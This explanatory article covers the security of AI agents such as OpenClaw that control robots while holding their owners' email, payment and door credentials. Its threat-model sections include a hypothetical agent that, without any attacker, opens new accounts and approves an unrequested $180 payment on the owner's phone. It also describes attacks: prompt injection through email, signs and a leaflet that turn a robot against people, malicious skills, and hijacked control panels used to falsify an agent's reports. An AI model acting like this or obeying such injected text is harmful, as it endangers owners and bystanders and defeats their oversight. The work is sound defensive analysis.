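# Security of AI agents that control robots and hold people's identity credentials

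## What an agent with a robot body and a person's credentials is

An embodied agent is an AI agent that receives a robot's sensor data and chooses the robot's actions. Its software is ordinary agent software, which consists of a large language model, tools that the model can call, and an agent runtime, the program that runs the model in a loop until it finishes the task. The runtime also stores the agent's memory and any passwords, tokens or card details that the owner has handed over. In 2026 developers began connecting these runtimes, which had mostly handled email, calendars and web accounts, to robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids. A single installation can then log in as its owner and also move a machine. A stolen credential may be enough to move the robot, and control of the robot may expose the credentials.

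Most of the early projects use OpenClaw, an open-source runtime by the developer Peter Steinberger that first appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on a computer its owner controls and takes orders through chat apps. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the program breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and interrupts the user only for passwords or payment details. A friend of the article's writer planned to give it a preloaded card with a $100 limit. By March 2026 people in China were queuing to get it onto their laptops (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*). By May it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), a study of four such runtimes. The robotics industry then took an interest. In October, *Nvidia CEO Jensen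 Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics* (Moore, 2026) reported that Huang had praised OpenClaw and called for controls on it.

### A hypothetical household

Suppose someone keeps a humanoid robot at home, and the agent running it holds the owner's email account, payment card, pharmacy login and front-door code. The owner sends the agent a chat message asking it to collect a prescription.

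The agent has to find the pharmacy's notice in the mailbox, log in to the pharmacy's website to check that the order is ready, and pay. People already give software agents office work like this. Then the robot, a heavy machine, has to get through the front door, walk along the pavement to the shop, convince the pharmacist that it has come for this customer's medicine, carry the medicine home, and let itself back in.

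Present home robots fall well short of this. Fortune (2026) quoted a woman who found it "amazing" to watch one sort the shoes at her doorway, but thought it was not very efficient and too big for a small house. Humanoids of any kind are still rare, with a little over 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia. The errand is useful because it requires every part of the system at once, including parts that already work separately.

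### From chat message to motor

A much smaller request follows the same route. Intel's guide to a demonstration it built, *OpenClaw + AgenticROS Deployment*, traces the command "Move the robot forward 1 meter" from the chat window to the robot's movement.

The message first reaches the gateway, the part of the runtime that receives events and blocks senders the owner has not approved. The gateway also receives timer events and messages from other web services, so an agent can start work without anyone typing. The runtime then builds a prompt that, according to Pirch and colleagues, combines the new message with the session's history, relevant memories, the agent's standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It sends the prompt to the model, which may run on the same computer or on a company's servers.

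The model returns text, which may include a tool call. A tool call is the name of a tool plus the values to run it with. In Intel's case, the call is a movement command with a distance of 1.0. The model can reach the robot only through tool calls. The runtime reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

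A tool is a program with defined inputs, while a skill is mostly a written description of how to achieve something. The model chooses which tools to call as it follows the skill. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can therefore produce different actions depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. This matters for security because reviewing the text of a "fetch the parcel" skill is not enough to establish what the robot will do.

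A command gate is a check outside the model that allows, limits or blocks each command. If the system has one, it belongs between the tool call and the robot.

The tool passes its command to the robot's middleware, the software layer that lets the robot's programs exchange messages. On most research robots this is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. A ROS 2 program can publish a stream of messages on a named channel, called a topic; call a service and get an answer; or start an action, a longer job such as driving to a point on a map. Intel's one-metre request becomes a velocity message on a topic that carries forward and turning speed. A request such as "Navigate to the kitchen" becomes an action, and ROS 2's navigation software plans the route.

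Controllers then turn the requested velocity into wheel speeds on a wheeled robot, or into target positions for the leg joints on a humanoid. On a humanoid, they do this many times a second while keeping the robot upright. Motor drivers then adjust the electric current in each joint, which produces force. This last step, which converts a software command into physical movement or force, is called actuation.

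The layers run at very different speeds. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) found that in *ROSClaw*, which joins OpenClaw to ROS 2, the model took 1 to 3 seconds to produce a step, while delivering the command took less than a millisecond on the same machine and at most 100 milliseconds over a remote link. A language model cannot balance a robot at that pace, so it sets goals and the faster layers carry them out. What the robot does while it waits for the next instruction therefore depends on the controllers.

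Information also travels back from the robot. In Intel's demonstration, the plugin that connects OpenClaw to ROS 2 reads the robot's estimate of how far it has gone and stops the robot after about a metre. Camera images can go all the way to the model, including any writing in view.

### Where the credentials are

An OpenClaw-style agent needs a key for the model service, logins for the accounts it works in, and access to local files. The runtime stores credentials and permissions in the agent's persistent state, the data kept between sessions. Pirch and colleagues found that in many of these agents, the model's output, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain. An operating system, by contrast, has a protected core that decides which program may open which file. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw, is a partial exception because it prevents the agent from accessing credentials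 directly.

Set-up guides show how the secrets get onto the computer. The robot maker Hiwonder's tutorial, *OpenClaw Applications*, has the user choose "Local (this machine)" and paste in a key for OpenAI's models. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial, the agent joins WhatsApp as a linked device, which keeps the computer logged in to the owner's account. One robot skill in OpenClaw's public registry takes the access tokens for its messaging apps as plain configuration values.

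The runtime's location determines which computers can read all this. Matthieu's *AgenticROS* post says that with AgenticROS, the open-source plugin that Intel used, the agent can run on the robot's own computer, on a laptop or server in the same building, or on a cloud server that reaches the robot over the internet. If it runs on the robot, anyone who gains root access (full administrative control) to the robot's computer can read whatever the runtime can read. If it runs elsewhere, the credentials can stay off the robot, but the computer that holds them can still send the robot commands.

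In the household, the computer that runs the agent can read all four credentials. The robot's computer can read them too if the agent runs there. Otherwise, the robot needs at most the door code, and it needs no credentials if the agent opens a smart lock over the network. The company that hosts the model receives everything in the prompt, including any door code the owner types into the chat. Copies can also end up in memory, and AgenticROS offers a memory service that makes any fact one agent stores immediately available to every other agent on the same host.

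Some early users were wary. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a researcher writes that he refused to install OpenClaw on his work laptop and instead ran it on a fresh computer used for nothing else. His caution seems reasonable, given that Krebs on Security (2026) reported hundreds of exposed OpenClaw servers.

### Credentials, and whose identity they carry

A human identity credential is anything that lets its holder act as a particular person. The main kinds work differently and give an agent different powers.

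| Credential | How it works | What it gives an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The service compares a secret with its own record | Login from anywhere, unless the service also demands a second proof |
| Session token | The service issues it after a login, and a browser or app keeps it | The person's open account until the token expires or the service cancels it, usually with no further check |
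| Passkey | A private key on a device or in a password manager signs a challenge from one particular site | Login to that site only; a copycat site gets nothing it can reuse |
| Payment card | A number, expiry date and security code, or a token that stands for them | Purchases up to the card's limit, sometimes after the bank contacts the cardholder |
| Digital ID | A government or other issuer signs a record that the person keeps in a phone wallet | Proof of name, age or entitlement, where someone accepts it |
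| Door badge or code | A lock checks a radio chip or a number | Entry to the building |

The agent can use an account without seeing its password. If the owner logs in to the pharmacy once in the browser that the agent controls, the agent has the session token, which for most purposes works as well as the password. The mailbox is probably the widest grant of the four, since many websites let anyone who can read the owner's email reset the owner's password.

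The errand involves three identities, which tend to be hard to tell apart in logs. The owner has accounts with the pharmacy and the bank. The robot has a device identity, typically a serial number and a cryptographic key that the maker installs, which networks and cloud services use to identify the machine that is connecting. The agent may have no identity of its own, but it can be given one. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson, for example, gave his agent a separate email account and invited it to Basecamp, a project-management service, as he would a colleague. The agent signed up and posted a greeting under its own name.

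The household's agent, by contrast, logs in with the owner's password. This is impersonation, so services cannot tell the agent from the owner. The pharmacy's records show that the customer logged in and paid, and they would show the same if the agent had ordered the wrong thing or if a thief had been steering it. To shut the agent out, the owner has to change the password.

Under delegated authority, the agent uses its own identity and holds a limited, revocable grant that names the person it acts for. The grant's scope is the actions, resources, amounts and period it covers. A suitable grant here might let this agent collect one named prescription today and spend up to $40. The owner could cancel it without changing any password, and the pharmacy's log would record both the agent and the customer.

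Prompt injection happens when a model treats text, speech or an image from an untrusted source as an instruction. The household's agent reads email from strangers, who can include instructions addressed to it. The runtime puts these instructions and the owner's requests into the same stream of text, so nothing in the prompt reliably separates them. All four runtimes that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted data this way. For a robot, the injected instruction can also come from a sign on a wall or a voice in the street.

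A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The term is older than language models and also applies to programs that don't use them. Prompt injection is one common way of producing a confused deputy. If a visitor persuades the household's agent to open the front door, the lock works correctly and the code is valid. Better protection for the stored code would not stop the visitor, who never learns it.

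### What developers have built

The best-known integration connects OpenClaw to the Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid that sells for about $16,000. Humanoid.guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot*, which relies on a Medium post, describes users texting commands such as "forward 1m" and receiving camera images. The software behind that description is a Unitree skill listed on ClawHub's *Robotics* page, in OpenClaw's public registry. A review on the page found that many of the robot adapters are stubs that report a successful connection and return canned data. The listing is therefore poor evidence that anyone has used the skill to move a G1.

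Better evidence comes from Cardenas and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw on a Unitree G1, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a small wheeled TurtleBot3. They did their full evaluation on the TurtleBot3 and only confirmatory runs on the other two. Some of the 40 tasks were as simple as driving forward a metre, but others, such as "Make yourself useful", left the model to work out what the robot should do, within limits that a separate check enforced. The researchers added eight robot tools, which read from the robot, configure it or command it. None of these tools involves personal accounts.

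Companies have gone further in their announcements. DeepMirror (2026) said in a March press release that it had integrated OpenClaw with its own robot software on Unitree hardware, so that OpenClaw plans the task and DeepMirror's code turns each step into a skill that an operator can monitor or abort. The release includes no test results. Dimensional, another maker of robot software, accepts OpenClaw as the controlling agent and lists its G1 support as beta.

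Intel's demonstration had less autonomy than the ROSClaw trials and moved only a simulated robot, a JAKA Kargo, around a simulated warehouse. A person asked for a picture, a straight movement or a turn, and the model chose the matching tool and its values. The demonstration used no personal credentials. The model ran locally with the key field left blank, and the configuration allowed only three plugins, one each for the robot, memory and serving models.

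*Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes a hobbyist's project in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was given control of a $415 desktop robot arm, a webcam and an eight-year-old Raspberry Pi computer. Codex did most of the engineering toward a goal that Bercik set. It set up the Pi and installed the control software, and much of the early work went into code that cuts power when a motor overloads. Codex had much more freedom than Claude had in November 2025 in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), where staff programmed robot dogs with and without Claude's help and directed the work themselves. Bercik's equipment list contains no email or payment account.

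"OpenClaw controls the arm" can describe quite different systems, even when the arm is the same. In the forum post *AgileX NERO Robotic Arm Control with OpenClaw*, the model does little more than match the word "wave" to a fixed script. In *Controlling the Nero Robotic Arm with OpenClaw*, the agent writes new Python control code from the user's description. A reviewer can read the first system's movements in advance but not the second's. A researcher at the MIT Media Lab left even more to the agent, giving OpenClaw the code for a table of 900 motorised pins and no tasks, and asking it only to discover itself through physical form.

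None of these robot projects included a set of credentials like the household's. The closest match, MacSparky's *I Built the Perfect AI Robot. Then I Pulled the Plug*, doesn't involve a physical robot. The writer gave OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini, access to his email, his invoicing system and the platform that hosts his courses. It could work on its own schedule, including while he slept. He called it the assistant he had always wanted, but shut it down after a few weeks.

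## Working out what can go wrong, compared with a software agent

MacSparky's agent could have sent a client the wrong invoice or leaked the contents of a mailbox, but it could not have left a front door open. Anyone who connects a robot to such an agent needs to know which new harms become possible. Security engineers usually work this out with a threat model, a written account of what in a system needs protecting, who might attack it and from where, and what an attack would lead to. The method is much the same with or without a robot, but a robot adds entries to the threat model and connects some that used to be separate.

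### Building the threat model

The first step is to list the assets. In the prescription household, these include the owner's email account, payment card, pharmacy login and door code, as well as the medicine, the robot, and whatever its camera and microphones record. The list also includes the people in the house and those the robot passes on the pavement. It helps to note what else each credential gives access to, since someone with access to the email account, for example, can use it to reset passwords for other accounts.

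The next step is to identify the entry points, the places where information or commands enter the system. Tracing a command from the chat window to the motors is a good way to find them, since an outsider might be able to insert something at each handover. The household's entry points are the chat app, incoming email, websites, downloaded skills, the model service, the robot maker's cloud account, software updates, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, the camera, the microphones, and the sockets and buttons on the robot itself.

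Attackers may well target the systems that support a robot instead of the robot itself. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues that attackers gain more by breaking into a management console, cloud service or update channel than by attacking a single robot, because doing so may let them influence many devices at once. ESET sells protection for such systems, and the article has no figures on robot break-ins, but his reasoning seems right for anyone who runs a fleet. It seems to apply to households too, since they depend on the same cloud services.

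What an attacker can reach depends on where they are. A remote attacker needs only an internet connection. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a network configuration flaw in NemoClaw that let malicious websites reach Ollama, the program that serves the model, and plant lasting instructions in the agent, even though the model ran on the user's own computer.

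Someone within radio range might be a neighbour or a person in a parked car. An advisory in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases combine several flaws to take complete control of ECOVACS mowers, vacuums and other robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that humanoids have had this problem too.

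People near the robot can talk to it, hold something up to its camera, press its buttons or plug in a cable. Most of these actions take no technical skill. The household's robot also goes out on the pavement and to the pharmacy, so people there can do the same things.

Suppliers already have some access to the system. The robot's maker can send it new software, the company that hosts the model can read the prompts, and whoever writes a skill can tell the agent what to do. ESET says that since March 2026 it has scanned nearly 800,000 agent skills, blocked more than 3,000 as malicious and flagged another 25,000 as suspicious. Those figures cover AI agents in general, so they don't show how many of the skills were for robots.

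The owner also belongs on the list, because an owner may order the robot to hurt someone. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly ordered them to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task, but a threat model should not rely on refusal to stop a malicious owner.

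Attackers can also change position. A remote thief who steals the owner's chat session becomes the owner as far as the agent can tell.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for rare expertise is no longer a good reason to give less weight to an attack on a consumer robot, because generative AI tools can now automate work that once took detailed knowledge of ROS and of robots' internals.

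The list of harms is most useful when each entry describes something that happens to someone. "Loss of confidentiality" is hard to rank against "loss of control", but most people can compare "a stranger reads the owner's prescriptions" with "the robot falls on a child".

The last step is to trace attack paths from the entry points to the harms. These paths cross trust boundaries, which are points where information passes into a part of the system with more power to decide or act. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write an attack as A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker breaches, M is the technique, P is the series of boundaries the attack then passes through, and E is the final effect.

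Recording B₀ separately from M prevents a common confusion between attacks through the physical surroundings and attacks through the sensor. A sign that the camera reads correctly and the model wrongly follows is an attack through the surroundings, while a light shone into the camera to make it misread the scene is an attack through the sensor. Both might cause the same collision, but a better camera would help only against the second attack.

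When an agent holds credentials, it helps to record whose authority each step uses. A path might begin with a stranger who has no authority, continue through an agent that is logged in as the owner, and end at a lock that accepts the owner's code. The point where the stranger's request starts to carry the owner's authority is usually a good place for a control, although blocking any step breaks the path.

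Some paths to harm involve no attacker. Suppose the pharmacy has run out of the medicine, so the agent uses the owner's mailbox to open an account at another pharmacy and sends the robot there across a busy road. Software that looks for intruders would find nothing wrong, because every login is valid and every command comes from the authorized agent.

Engineers have traditionally treated accidental faults as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that in embodied AI the two often have similar consequences. An attacker's laser or a chance reflection can confuse a robot's distance sensor. An agent that exceeds its instructions should therefore go through the same analysis as one that an attacker has misled. Stronger passwords won't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but limits on what the agent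 may buy and where the robot may go will work in both cases.

### What a body changes

Someone who steals a software agent's credential can get data, money or the ability to impersonate someone. If the agent also controls a robot, the thief may be able to move the machine too. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that in February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer building a remote-control app with the help of AI, found he could control 6,700 DJI vacuum cleaners around the world. DJI's servers had not properly checked which machines he was allowed to control. In the household, the agent takes orders from the owner's chat account, so anyone who gets into that account can command the robot.

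Access to a robot can also yield credentials. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark vacuum cleaners that each carried a certificate for connecting to the maker's cloud service. The certificates had such broad permissions that anyone who extracted one could command other vacuums in the same cloud region. A researcher tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained remote control of the second. On models with the hardware, this access included the live camera, map of the home and Wi-Fi password. The company fixed the problem in July 2026.

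The robot's companion app can also leak credentials. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025) records that app plugins for some ECOVACS robots did not properly verify the server's identity, so an attacker could intercept traffic and obtain authentication tokens. The potential harm is greater with an embodied agent because the robot's computer may hold the owner's email and bank logins as well as the robot's own keys.

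Anything the robot sees or hears is also input to the model. Liu and colleagues observe that ordinary content can acquire "physical authority" once it becomes part of the control loop. VicOne, a company that sells robot security, demonstrated that a printed leaflet could change a robot dog's heart gesture into a fighting pose, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. A software agent also reads text from strangers, but its owner can limit which mailboxes and websites it opens, whereas nobody can control in advance all the text a robot will see on its way to the pharmacy.

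Finally, a robot can perform acts that services treat as signs of a human. It can press the button on a security key, hold a card against a reader, or pick up a phone and tap "approve". These checks were a reasonable defence against distant thieves and software because neither could physically handle the key, card or phone.

Physical harm is also harder to repair. Banks can refund payments and administrators can restore deleted files from backups, but nobody can undo a crushed hand. Feng and colleagues describe physical actions as typically irreversible, so they treat recovery after a failure as a separate requirement from resistance to failure.

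Small errors also matter more, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. A robot that starts two degrees off course will be about 35 centimetres to one side after ten metres, enough to hit the frame of a doorway. Normally it would notice and correct itself, but if an attacker has tampered with its estimate of its position, its corrections may make the error worse. Liu and colleagues warn that an error at one step can grow over a long task, so checking each command separately can miss a problem that builds up over fifty commands.

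There is also little time for checks. Cardenas and colleagues measured 1 to 3 seconds per step for the model, so a robot walking at one metre per second would cover one to three metres before the next instruction arrived. A slow check, such as asking the owner or a second language model, can work before the robot leaves the house, but stopping the robot at the kerb requires something much faster.

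Attacks may also spread between nearby robots. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a Bluetooth and Wi-Fi flaw in several Unitree models that could let one compromised robot infect others. The researcher Olivier Laflamme made a similar claim about a later G1 flaw, though Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that he tested it only on two robots in one room. Taking the robots off the internet would not stop an infection that travels over their own radios. The risk is mostly theoretical for a household with one humanoid, but a warehouse with fifty should plan for it.

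### Four paths through the prescription errand

These paths are hypothetical. They assume that the agent acts as the owner and that the robot can open the front door.

| Entry | Gain | Harm | Reversibility | Control that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remote thief steals the owner's chat session | The power to give the agent orders as the owner | The robot opens the front door and the thief walks in | The owner can cancel the session, but may never recover stolen goods, and an injury may be permanent | A command gate that opens the door only after the owner approves on a separate device |
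| An attacker in radio range gains root access to the robot, which also runs the agent | All four credentials | The attacker buys goods, resets passwords and reads medical records | The owner can replace the credentials and dispute the payments, but cannot make the records private again | Running the agent on another computer and keeping personal credentials off the robot |
| A stranger outside the pharmacy holds up a sign, and the model obeys it | Use of the agent's authority, without learning any secret | The robot hands over the medicine | The pharmacy may replace it, but the owner may miss a dose and the stranger may take the medicine | A command gate that allows the robot to release the package only at home |
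| No attacker: the agent decides to buy a $180 substitute, and the robot taps "approve" on the owner's unlocked phone | A payment approval that the bank attributes to the owner | The owner takes the wrong medicine | The pharmacy may refund the money, but the medicine may do lasting damage | A card limit of $40 that a tap on the phone cannot raise |

In every row of the table, the owner can replace or cancel the credential more easily than undo what was done with it. Quick revocation is valuable, but it comes too late to prevent the worst outcomes. The controls in the table therefore act before the robot does something irreversible, and all of them work outside the model.

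Each control blocks only the path in its own row. For instance, moving the agent to another computer keeps the credentials away from someone who has taken over the robot, but that person can still move the robot. They may also be able to use the credentials without seeing them. With root access, they can replace the camera images that the robot sends to the agent, and the false images might lead the agent to make a payment or unlock a door. The threat model needs one path for moving the robot and another for misusing the credentials through false images.

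The $40 limit has a similar weakness. It blocks the $180 purchase but would allow a $15 purchase of medicine that is just as dangerous to take. A grant that covers only the named prescription would be better, if the pharmacy can enforce it.

### What the published frameworks cover

A team can start its lists from published work. The most detailed model for humanoids is in *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), which reviews 89 studies and sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers. The physical layer covers the robot's structure and actuators. Above it are sensing and perception, data processing (including the real-time control loops), middleware, decision-making, the application layer for particular tasks, and the social interface, where the robot interacts with people.

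Researchers set every attack against every defence in a risk-weighted matrix and used it to score three humanoid robots: SoftBank's Pepper, the Unitree G1 EDU and Digit. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Buyers can compare robots this way, but the scores are based on published attacks and cannot account for unpublished ones.

They also found that several sensor attacks have concrete countermeasures, while attacks through the social interface are well documented but have few validated defences. That is a problem for the household, whose robot has to deal with a pharmacist and strangers in the street.

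Three surveys from 2026 give more attention to the AI models themselves. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues draw on more than 500 papers and argue that every added capability brings new vulnerabilities. The outermost layer they describe, the agentic system, adds memory, tool use and self-evolution, so it is the closest match to an OpenClaw-style agent. Liu and colleagues divide the system into twelve attack surfaces by where an attack first enters. Feng and colleagues focus on how faults and attacks move between layers.

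| Framework | Main divisions | Most useful for | Nearest entry to a personal credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surve and colleagues | Seven layers of a humanoid | Comparing robots | User data that the robot should protect |
| Li and colleagues | Perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, agentic system | Seeing what memory and tools add to the risk | Leaks from the agent's memory, and misuse of its tools |
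| Liu and colleagues | Five layers with twelve attack surfaces | Tracing a path from its entry point | External services, with delegated authority as an open problem |
| Feng and colleagues | Physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, cloud–edge and data | Analysing accidents and attacks together | Private data that passes between the robot and the cloud |

None of the four papers gives a person's credentials their own category. Surve and colleagues' seven layers are all parts of the robot, so the owner's mailbox and bank account fall outside the model, even if some of the 39 attacks involve stolen logins. Li and colleagues list a memory leak as a privacy breach, but someone who obtains a leaked session token can also act as the owner. Feng and colleagues likewise treat personal information in their cloud layer as data to keep private. Liu and colleagues come closest.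 They ask whether information comes from an authenticated user and want researchers to treat delegated authority as a central subject, but their twelve surfaces don't include the owner's accounts.

A team could work through every category in any of these frameworks and still miss the pharmacy login. The simplest remedy is to list every account the agent can use alongside the framework's categories, then check for each category whether an attacker there could reach or use each account.

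Research is also limited in some areas that affect the security of credentials. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. The attacks were concentrated on perception and on the interfaces that turn plans into actions, while long-term memory and networking received much less attention. Those two areas matter for credentials because an OpenClaw-style agent may keep secrets in its memory, and it uses them over the network.

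### Reading the vulnerability figures

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public vulnerability database on 2 December 2026. The database collects known flaws in robots and drones and in the AI software they use. VicOne helped build it. VicOne's researchers also organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the first results, which used data up to 16 November.

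Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require existing access to the machine. Only 255 of the records are about robots, and 167 of those (65.5%) described flaws that someone could attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical safety effects, but stressed that this was its own analysis rather than a count of proven attacks.

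Only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the rest may have unconfirmed fixes, but an owner should not assume that a published flaw in a robot has a patch.

These are good reasons to include network and radio attackers in a threat model. They don't show how often anyone attacks robots, because the database includes flaws that people have reported, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

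Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) shows how much the number of known vulnerabilities depends on how people search for them. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI agents to examine ten versions of the software that connects devices to networks. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities in about 90 hours, and running the models cost at most about $2,300. An earlier investigation had taken roughly nine months of manual code analysis. Of the 99 vulnerabilities, 66 were new, so the number of known flaws rose even though the devices were no less secure than before.

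The tools used to look for flaws also affect which ones are found. Forescout's system found only 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities in a comparison set, and it was better at finding memory errors than mistakes in a program's logic. Totals also depend on what counts as a flaw. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier collection of more than 280 flaws, but it included general weaknesses as well as exploitable vulnerabilities, so comparing that total with the new database's 255 robot records would not show whether robots have improved.

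Evidence of real attacks is much scarcer. *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* lists 34 published flaws in software from Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, and 22 of them have public exploits. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks, and none of the 34 is in it. That is mildly reassuring, but attacks could go unnoticed, because a home robot may keep poor logs and its owner may blame a bug when it misbehaves. VicOne says it tracked more than 20 incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines over 18 months, but that total mixes attacks with flaws that researchers only reported. Calculating an attack rate would require counts of confirmed attacks and of robots in use, and nobody appears to have published both.

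### Whether the combination is anything new

A sceptic could say that securing these agents is just software-agent security plus industrial-control security. Security teams already deal with stolen tokens and injected instructions in software agents, and people have spent decades securing the factory computers that move heavy machines.

The sceptic is mostly right about the controls. Janosik recommends that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits follow fixed rules that the AI cannot change, and Computer Weekly traces the principle to aviation, industrial control and medical devices. The controls in the errand table, such as spending limits, separate approval and keeping secrets off exposed computers, are also familiar.

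Surve and colleagues reply that industrial frameworks work well for analysing control loops but lack the detail needed for AI decision-making, human interaction and robots that move around by themselves. They call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities and anyone can walk up to them. The criticism is fair, but by itself it may only mean that the industrial frameworks need updating.

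A better reason for a joint analysis is that two competent reviews can both miss some harms. One specialist might check a household's credentials while another checks its robot. The first confirms that the door code stays secret, and the second confirms that the robot moves slowly and keeps its distance from people. Neither would catch a visitor who persuades the agent to open the front door, because the code never leaks and the robot moves safely. Most of the controls can come from the two older fields, but someone has to trace the harms that involve both the credentials and the robot. A company with separate teams for accounts and robots may not have assigned anyone to do this.

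There appears to be no public case in which one compromise exploited both a person's credentials and a humanoid's body. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack of any kind on humanoids, though a case may have gone unreported or attracted little notice since then. The Shark vacuums come closest, because one certificate led to both control of a machine and a household's Wi-Fi password. But the researcher owned both vacuums, a Wi-Fi password doesn't identify a person, and a vacuum cleaner can't open a door.

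Recorded Future considers a major cyber-physical incident involving embodied AI "almost certain" within the next decade. It sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. Still, the absence of a case so far is only weak evidence that such an attack would be difficult, because attackers have had very few targets. Humanoids are still rare, and the early OpenClaw robots apparently held no identity credentials.

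## How agents leak or misuse the credentials they hold

Many OpenClaw installations on ordinary computers hold personal credentials, and a long record of incidents from 2026 shows how they lose them. An outsider may steal credentials from the agent's storage or control panel, or publish a malicious skill that steals them once the owner installs it. An outsider may also trick the agent into misusing a credential without ever obtaining it, and sometimes an agent misuses one with no outsider involved. The right response depends on the cause. Changing a password shuts out a thief who copied the old one, but it does not stop an agent that an outsider has misled from misusing the new one.

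### Theft from storage or an open control panel

Owners manage OpenClaw through a web control panel that only they should be able to open, but some left it open to the internet. In a warning reported by Krebs on Security, the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly said an outsider who finds a misconfigured panel can read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it uses. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* (2026), O'Reilly gained access to Slack accounts and months of chat history, and could send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator privileges.

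Someone who controls the panel may not need to copy anything. O'Reilly warned that an intruder could send data out through the services the agent already uses, which would look like normal traffic, and could hide or rewrite messages before the owner saw them. If the owner asked the agent whether anything odd had happened overnight, the intruder might alter or replace the answer.

Default settings seem largely to blame. Kaspersky says OpenClaw trusted any connection that appeared to come from its own computer, and some network set-ups made outside connections look that way. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* attributes the exposure to a default that accepted connections from every network instead of only from the local machine.

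BeyondMachines describes CVE-2026-25253, a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, which let an attacker steal the agent's authentication token if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attacker then had full control of the agent, even if it ran on a private network with its panel off the internet. Owners need version 2026.1.29 or later. Updating does not cancel keys that someone has already copied, so owners whose installations were exposed also have to replace every key and token.

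Published counts of exposed installations range from nearly 1,000 (Kaspersky) to more than 135,000 (*OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). BeyondMachines, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) and Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* give figures in between.

| Installations | Date | What the figure covers | Method | Reported by |
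|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 | Late January 2026 | Open to the public with no authentication at all | One researcher's scan with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices | Kaspersky |
| Over 1,800 | Reported 30 January 2026 | Exposed and leaking keys or other credentials | Not stated | OECD |
| Over 18,000 | Not stated | Exposed to attack from the internet | Investigation by Gen Threat Labs | Futurism |
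| Over 40,000 | Not stated, but after the January fix | Reachable from the internet, with about 15,200 open to an attacker running code on them | Research across 82 countries | BeyondMachines |
| Over 135,000 | Not stated | Exposed online, many with default settings | Internet-wide scan by Bitdefender | Mishcon de Reya |

These figures can all be right, because the two smallest cover installations that lacked a login or were leaking secrets, while the others cover installations that anyone could reach, including some that presumably asked for a password. OpenClaw also spread quickly after January, so later scans had more to find. Because the definitions differ, the series can't be used to calculate a growth rate. A scan may also count an installation twice if its address changes. All five figures are second-hand, and the OECD's comes from an AI-generated summary.

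None of these figures measures thefts. The 15,200 figure is probably the most useful for judging danger, since it covers machines that an attacker could both reach and take over. It is about 38% of the installations in that count.

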